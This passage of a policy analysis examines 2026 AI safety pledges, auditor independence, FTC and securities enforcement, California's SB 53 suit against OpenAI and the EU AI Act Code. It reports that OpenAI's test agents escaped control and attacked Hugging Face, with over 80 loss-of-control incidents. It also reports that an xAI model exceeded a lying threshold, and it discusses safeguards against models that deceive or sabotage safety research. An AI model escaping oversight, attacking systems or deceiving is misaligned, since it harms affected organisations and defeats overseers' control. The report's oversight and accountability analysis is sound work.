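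The companies promised four layers of controls. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that a White House task force adopted its charter in October. The task force met the companies' representatives on 3 December to set dates. The table combines the accord's text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, with the dates CNA reported.

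| Layer | Promise | Date |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal controls** | Monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; ensure that models don't hack into systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| **Internal team** | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | 31 December 2026 |
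| **External auditor or evaluator** | Independently assess whether the controls work as intended | 31 December 2026 |
| **Board committee** | Oversee the work, receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensure that the company fixes problems | First review of compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The December list of companies names SpaceX instead of xAI, for which Musk had signed. The date for the committee's review is less firm than others, since the companies only "will aim to" hold it by the end of January. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord "nonbinding".

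A company can hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards that the auditor will presumably check. An auditor hired that early could help make the standards precise, but would then be judging a document it had helped write. The board committee's first review is due the same day as the standards, so the committee may have little to examine except plans.

The accord sets almost no rules on who may act as an auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor prescribes a testing method. A company could choose an accounting firm, a nonprofit such as METR or a consultancy with no experience of frontier models. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access, which suggests that it sees such work as part of keeping its promise. But the White House's December statement mentions only hiring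 an "auditor", and METR does not take payment. If officials interpret that wording strictly, Anthropic may need another firm as well.

The standard is just as open, because the outside assessor must judge whether controls are "operating as intended" and the company decides what it intends. If a developer designs a filter to stop 90% of requests for help with a nerve agent, and it does, an auditor could truthfully report that the control works as intended, even if the remaining 10% were enough to cause a disaster. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which might lead to a stricter common test. But companies writing their own standards have a reason to choose ones they can all meet.

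The auditor reports to the board committee, and the companies didn't promise to publish even a summary of the findings. Illinois will require large developers to publish one.

### When the company chooses the auditor

An auditor can depend on a company for money, future work or access. Homewood and colleagues point out that auditors want to keep large clients, and that an auditor that also sells the company other services has a conflict of interest. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, losing one client could cost a specialist firm a large part of its income. But auditors also have a reason to protect their reputations, because a company that wants people to believe an audit's result has little reason to hire an auditor known for approving everything.

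That protection is weak if buyers can't tell good audits from bad ones. A professional auditor made this argument in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) and asked for rules on auditors under the accord, so that those who do the work properly don't lose business to those who don't. Established firms would benefit from such rules, but the concern is sound, because auditors in the Gujarat trial reported far more honestly when the factories no longer chose or paid them.

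Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR seems to meet that test. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to their models. In August 2026 it said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Another of Anthropic's evaluators, Accenture's AI business Faculty, meets the test less clearly. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership to sell services based on Claude, the kind of commercial tie that Homewood and colleagues warn about.

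METR still depends on Anthropic for access, and a company can end a voluntary arrangement with a critic. The evidence so far is mildly reassuring, since METR publicly rejected one of Anthropic's conclusions in May and got much deeper access in October. But METR's criticism did not stop Anthropic from launching a model. An evaluator would strain the relationship far more by advising against a flagship model's release a week before launch.

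A central fund like Gujarat's would not remove this pressure, because companies would still control evaluators' access. Evaluators would also need guaranteed access for a fixed period, so that a company could not shut out one whose findings it disliked. The accord provides neither the fund nor the guarantee. CNA reports that experts worry about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

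## What happens when a promise can be enforced by law

The White House accord of September 2026 is not legally binding, so a court could not order a company to hire the promised auditor merely because its chief executive signed it. But a company that publicises a safety promise and then breaks it may have deceived its customers, which is illegal even if the promise was voluntary. Securities law, contracts and statutes can also give a promise legal force.

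### When a broken promise is deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, explained in a 1983 policy statement that deception has three elements:

1. The company said something, did something or left something out.
2. This was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably.
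3. It was material, meaning likely to affect what consumers chose or did.

The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. It has already used section 5 against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a voluntary scheme for protecting Europeans' personal data.

xAI has made one unusually precise promise. Its August 2025 safety framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article setting out the Midas Project's findings. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

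The first element would be easy to prove, because xAI published the limit. On the second, a reasonable reader would probably expect the limit to cover every model unless the framework said otherwise. Materiality would be harder to prove because few customers read safety frameworks, though a programmer might well care whether a coding assistant lies about having tested its work. The FTC would also need to show more than a change of plan, for instance that xAI kept advertising the limit while selling a model that exceeded it.

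The White House signatories promised to protect children. A company that has given money to one child-safety charity could say it kept this promise, and a court would struggle to say what a reasonable parent had expected instead. But if the same company claimed to block all users under 13, the FTC could check whether it did.

The Cato Institute expects that the FTC could punish companies that break the September accord, because the companies made their promises in public. It also asks who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust", as the accord requires. A promise to have an outside auditor by 31 December would be much easier to enforce.

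The FTC can usually obtain only an order to stop for a first deception, but breaking that order can be expensive. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged breaches of an earlier FTC privacy order.

### Investors, customers and statutes

Under securities law, investors can sue a company over a materially false statement in the documents for a new listing without proving that the company lied on purpose. Anthropic, which has filed to sell shares to the public, warned investors in its filing to expect disproportionate attention from regulators, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. That warning makes it harder to claim that Anthropic hid the risk of regulation, but it would not excuse a false statement that a particular safeguard was working.

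General statements are as hard to enforce under securities law as under consumer law. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a US appeals court rejected a claim by shareholders who had relied on a health insurer's statements about its integrity and commitment to following the rules. The court found the statements too generic for a reasonable investor to rely on.

A public pledge is not usually a contract, because nobody gives the company anything in return. But a hospital that buys an AI system could, for example, have the developer promise in the contract to report any security breach within three days. The hospital could then sue if the developer failed to do so, but its patients usually could not.

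Officials can also bargain with companies. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reached a deal with OpenAI before the company completed its conversion to a for-profit structure. In Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), a coalition of more than 50 organisations complained that the deal did not adequately protect OpenAI's charitable mission. The coalition could ask Bonta to reopen it, but was not a party to the deal and probably could not enforce it.

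A statute such as California's SB 53 avoids many of these difficulties. It requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the state does not have to prove that anyone relied on a framework or lost money. However, only the attorney general can seek penalties. Private individuals cannot sue a developer for breaking its framework, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

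### The allegation against OpenAI under SB 53

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it was treating the model as its first with High hacking ability and "activating the associated safeguards".

The Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of leaving out some of those safeguards. OpenAI's framework calls for protections at this level against *misalignment*, where a model deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. The watchdog said these did not appear to be in place before the launch, which would break the framework and therefore SB 53.

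OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that a model needs the extra protections only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI's tests and its internal safety group had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. But the company conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on indirect tests.

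Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear. The Midas Project said that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already had the world's best results on tests of working autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity in the rules before the launch.

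The last point is sound because SB 53 lets a company revise its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons. To win a case, though, the attorney general would have to prove what the framework required in February, that the model met the conditions and that OpenAI had not complied. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against whoever wrote it, but it is unclear whether they would do the same with a safety framework.

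Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. After the Hugging Face attack in July, some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards, this time for large-scale internal use, according to Fortune (2026). No court appears to have decided whether OpenAI broke SB 53.

### Official inquiries and lawsuits

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A senior official told ABC News that the agency was examining allegations of unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). On 14 October the agency sent both companies demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands covered marketing materials and safety incidents, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security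 Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. An investigator would need information on both to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. The FTC has also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month and sued the company on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first a state has brought over the cyberattacks.

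The first of the suit's two claims is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about how safely it tested its models. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. Whether the controls were "strict" is open to argument, but whether anyone was watching the agents could be checked against records.

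The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms a community or a considerable number of people. This claim does not depend on a promise.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). These incidents are self-reported and are not confirmed attacks. The state is seeking a court order to change OpenAI's practices, any profits from misconduct, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The maximum penalty would be $400,000 if a judge counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI companies named in the suit, and $5 billion if the judge counted one violation by each company for each of a million misled users.

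OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. Other companies' incidents may show that the problem is hard to solve, but they would not make OpenAI's statements about its own testing true.

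News reports on the suit do not mention a claim under SB 53. One possible reason is that the Hugging Face attack probably falls outside the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. A month after the attack became public, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to cover models that could break through another company's security during training or testing.

The table separates accusations from official action.

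| Matter | Stage | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Midas Project: OpenAI broke SB 53 | Allegation | OpenAI denies it; no confirmed inquiry |
| FTC: OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Inquiry | Demands for documents and testimony |
| California: OpenAI's testing | Lawsuit | Filed 16 November; no ruling |
| Eight other states: ChatGPT's safety for users | Lawsuits | Filed 14 October; no ruling |
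| European Commission: OpenAI and Anthropic | Requests for information | More questions sent 6 November |

None of these matters had produced a public finding against a company by mid-November. The eight states' suits mostly concern children and vulnerable users, and Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) notes that their allegations of misleading safety claims are untested. Public Citizen and other nonprofits also sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX in November to stop further AI development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* (2026).

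### The European Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary promise attached to a law, the AI Act. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must find its own way to meet the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

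Signing the Code makes compliance more predictable. The Commission checks signatories mainly against the Code, and has said that companies that haven't signed may receive more requests for information. It must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But the fine is for breaking the Act, so a signatory that departs from the Code could still argue that it obeyed the law in another way.

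The Commission had to rely on companies' goodwill until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. In May, OpenAI offered it access to a hacking model, but Anthropic had not offered access to Mythos after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) describes two sets. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Act lets the Commission fine a company that gives incorrect or misleading answers.

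On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents their agents had caused and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. Virkkunen described the requests as a first step that could lead to an investigation, though some newspapers called them an investigation already.

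The companies may have a legal defence, though a court may have to decide whether it holds. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

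### Do legal deadlines change what companies do?

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But it said the documents had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules on who makes decisions.

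The table compares what four companies did before and after they came under legal duties or signed the Code.

| Company | Earlier conduct | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|
| **xAI** | Published only a draft framework by the Seoul deadline of February 2025 | Published a full one in August 2025, weeks after EU duties began |
| **Anthropic** | Had a detailed voluntary policy with a promise to pause | Wrote a separate document for SB 53 just before it took effect; withdrew the promise to pause two months later |
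| **Google** | Published its Gemini 2.5 Pro card about three weeks after launch in spring 2025 | Upgraded Gemini's Deep Think mode in February 2026 without publishing new risk evaluations |
| **Mistral** | Had no public framework | Signed the Code but still had no public framework in July 2026 |

Anthropic's document is the clearest sign that a law had an effect, because the company wrote it specifically for SB 53. But Gallagher calls it much thinner than the company's voluntary policy and says its risk levels trigger no binding safeguards. The state can enforce the document written for the law, but Anthropic's more demanding promises remain in the voluntary policy.

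The Google case is disputed. The upgraded Deep Think scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that the upgrade still ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier evaluations applied, and later added that it had done more safety tests. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. The Midas Project suspects that the upgraded Deep Think had run on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start. If the group is right, Google published its report late despite a legal duty to report on new models.

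Timing alone can't prove that a law caused a change. The companies might have revised the documents anyway, since they had promised frameworks in Seoul and their models were becoming more dangerous. xAI was also six months late with a voluntary promise, so it may simply have finished its draft.

Mistral's case doesn't settle the question either. The Code requires signatories with the most powerful models to give the Commission a framework but not to publish it in full, so Mistral may have one that outsiders can't see. A better test would compare developers just above and just below California's $500 million revenue threshold, before and after January 2026, but there are probably too few of them for a convincing result.

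### Did the pledges help or delay legislation?

Supporters of pledges can point to laws in California, New York and the EU, which all built on safety frameworks that companies had first written voluntarily. Legislators could see what developers already considered feasible, and a company that had promised to follow its own framework found it hard to object to a law requiring it to do so. Anthropic endorsed California's law, SB 53, before it passed.

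Critics reply that the laws also copied the pledges' main weakness, since companies still write the rules they must follow. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety testing and yearly outside audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then set up a working group on AI policy (Jenner & Block, *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps*, 2025). The state enacted SB 53 a year later without the audit requirement.

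OpenAI also tried to use voluntary commitments in place of state rules. In August 2025 it urged Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's requirements if it had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. A year later, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI supported SB 53 and asked for stronger safeguards. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes the change as a "surprising 180". Before the attack, the Future of Life Institute had found that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI took positions on legislation that did not match their leaders' reassuring public statements.

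The case that pledges delayed legislation is strongest in Washington, where companies have been making voluntary promises since 2023 and Congress has still not passed a general law on frontier AI. President Trump has tried to block state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them but did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks. But Congress has also failed for years to pass a comprehensive privacy law, so it might have done no more about AI without the pledges. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before any of these promises existed.

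People also disagree about whether legislators should now write the standards themselves. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has said that SB 53 is arguably better for leaving them open, because the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best rules. Gallagher agrees that legislators should not write the technical details but does not want companies to write them either. She suggests copying American accounting, in which an expert nonprofit sets the standards and a federal regulator oversees it.
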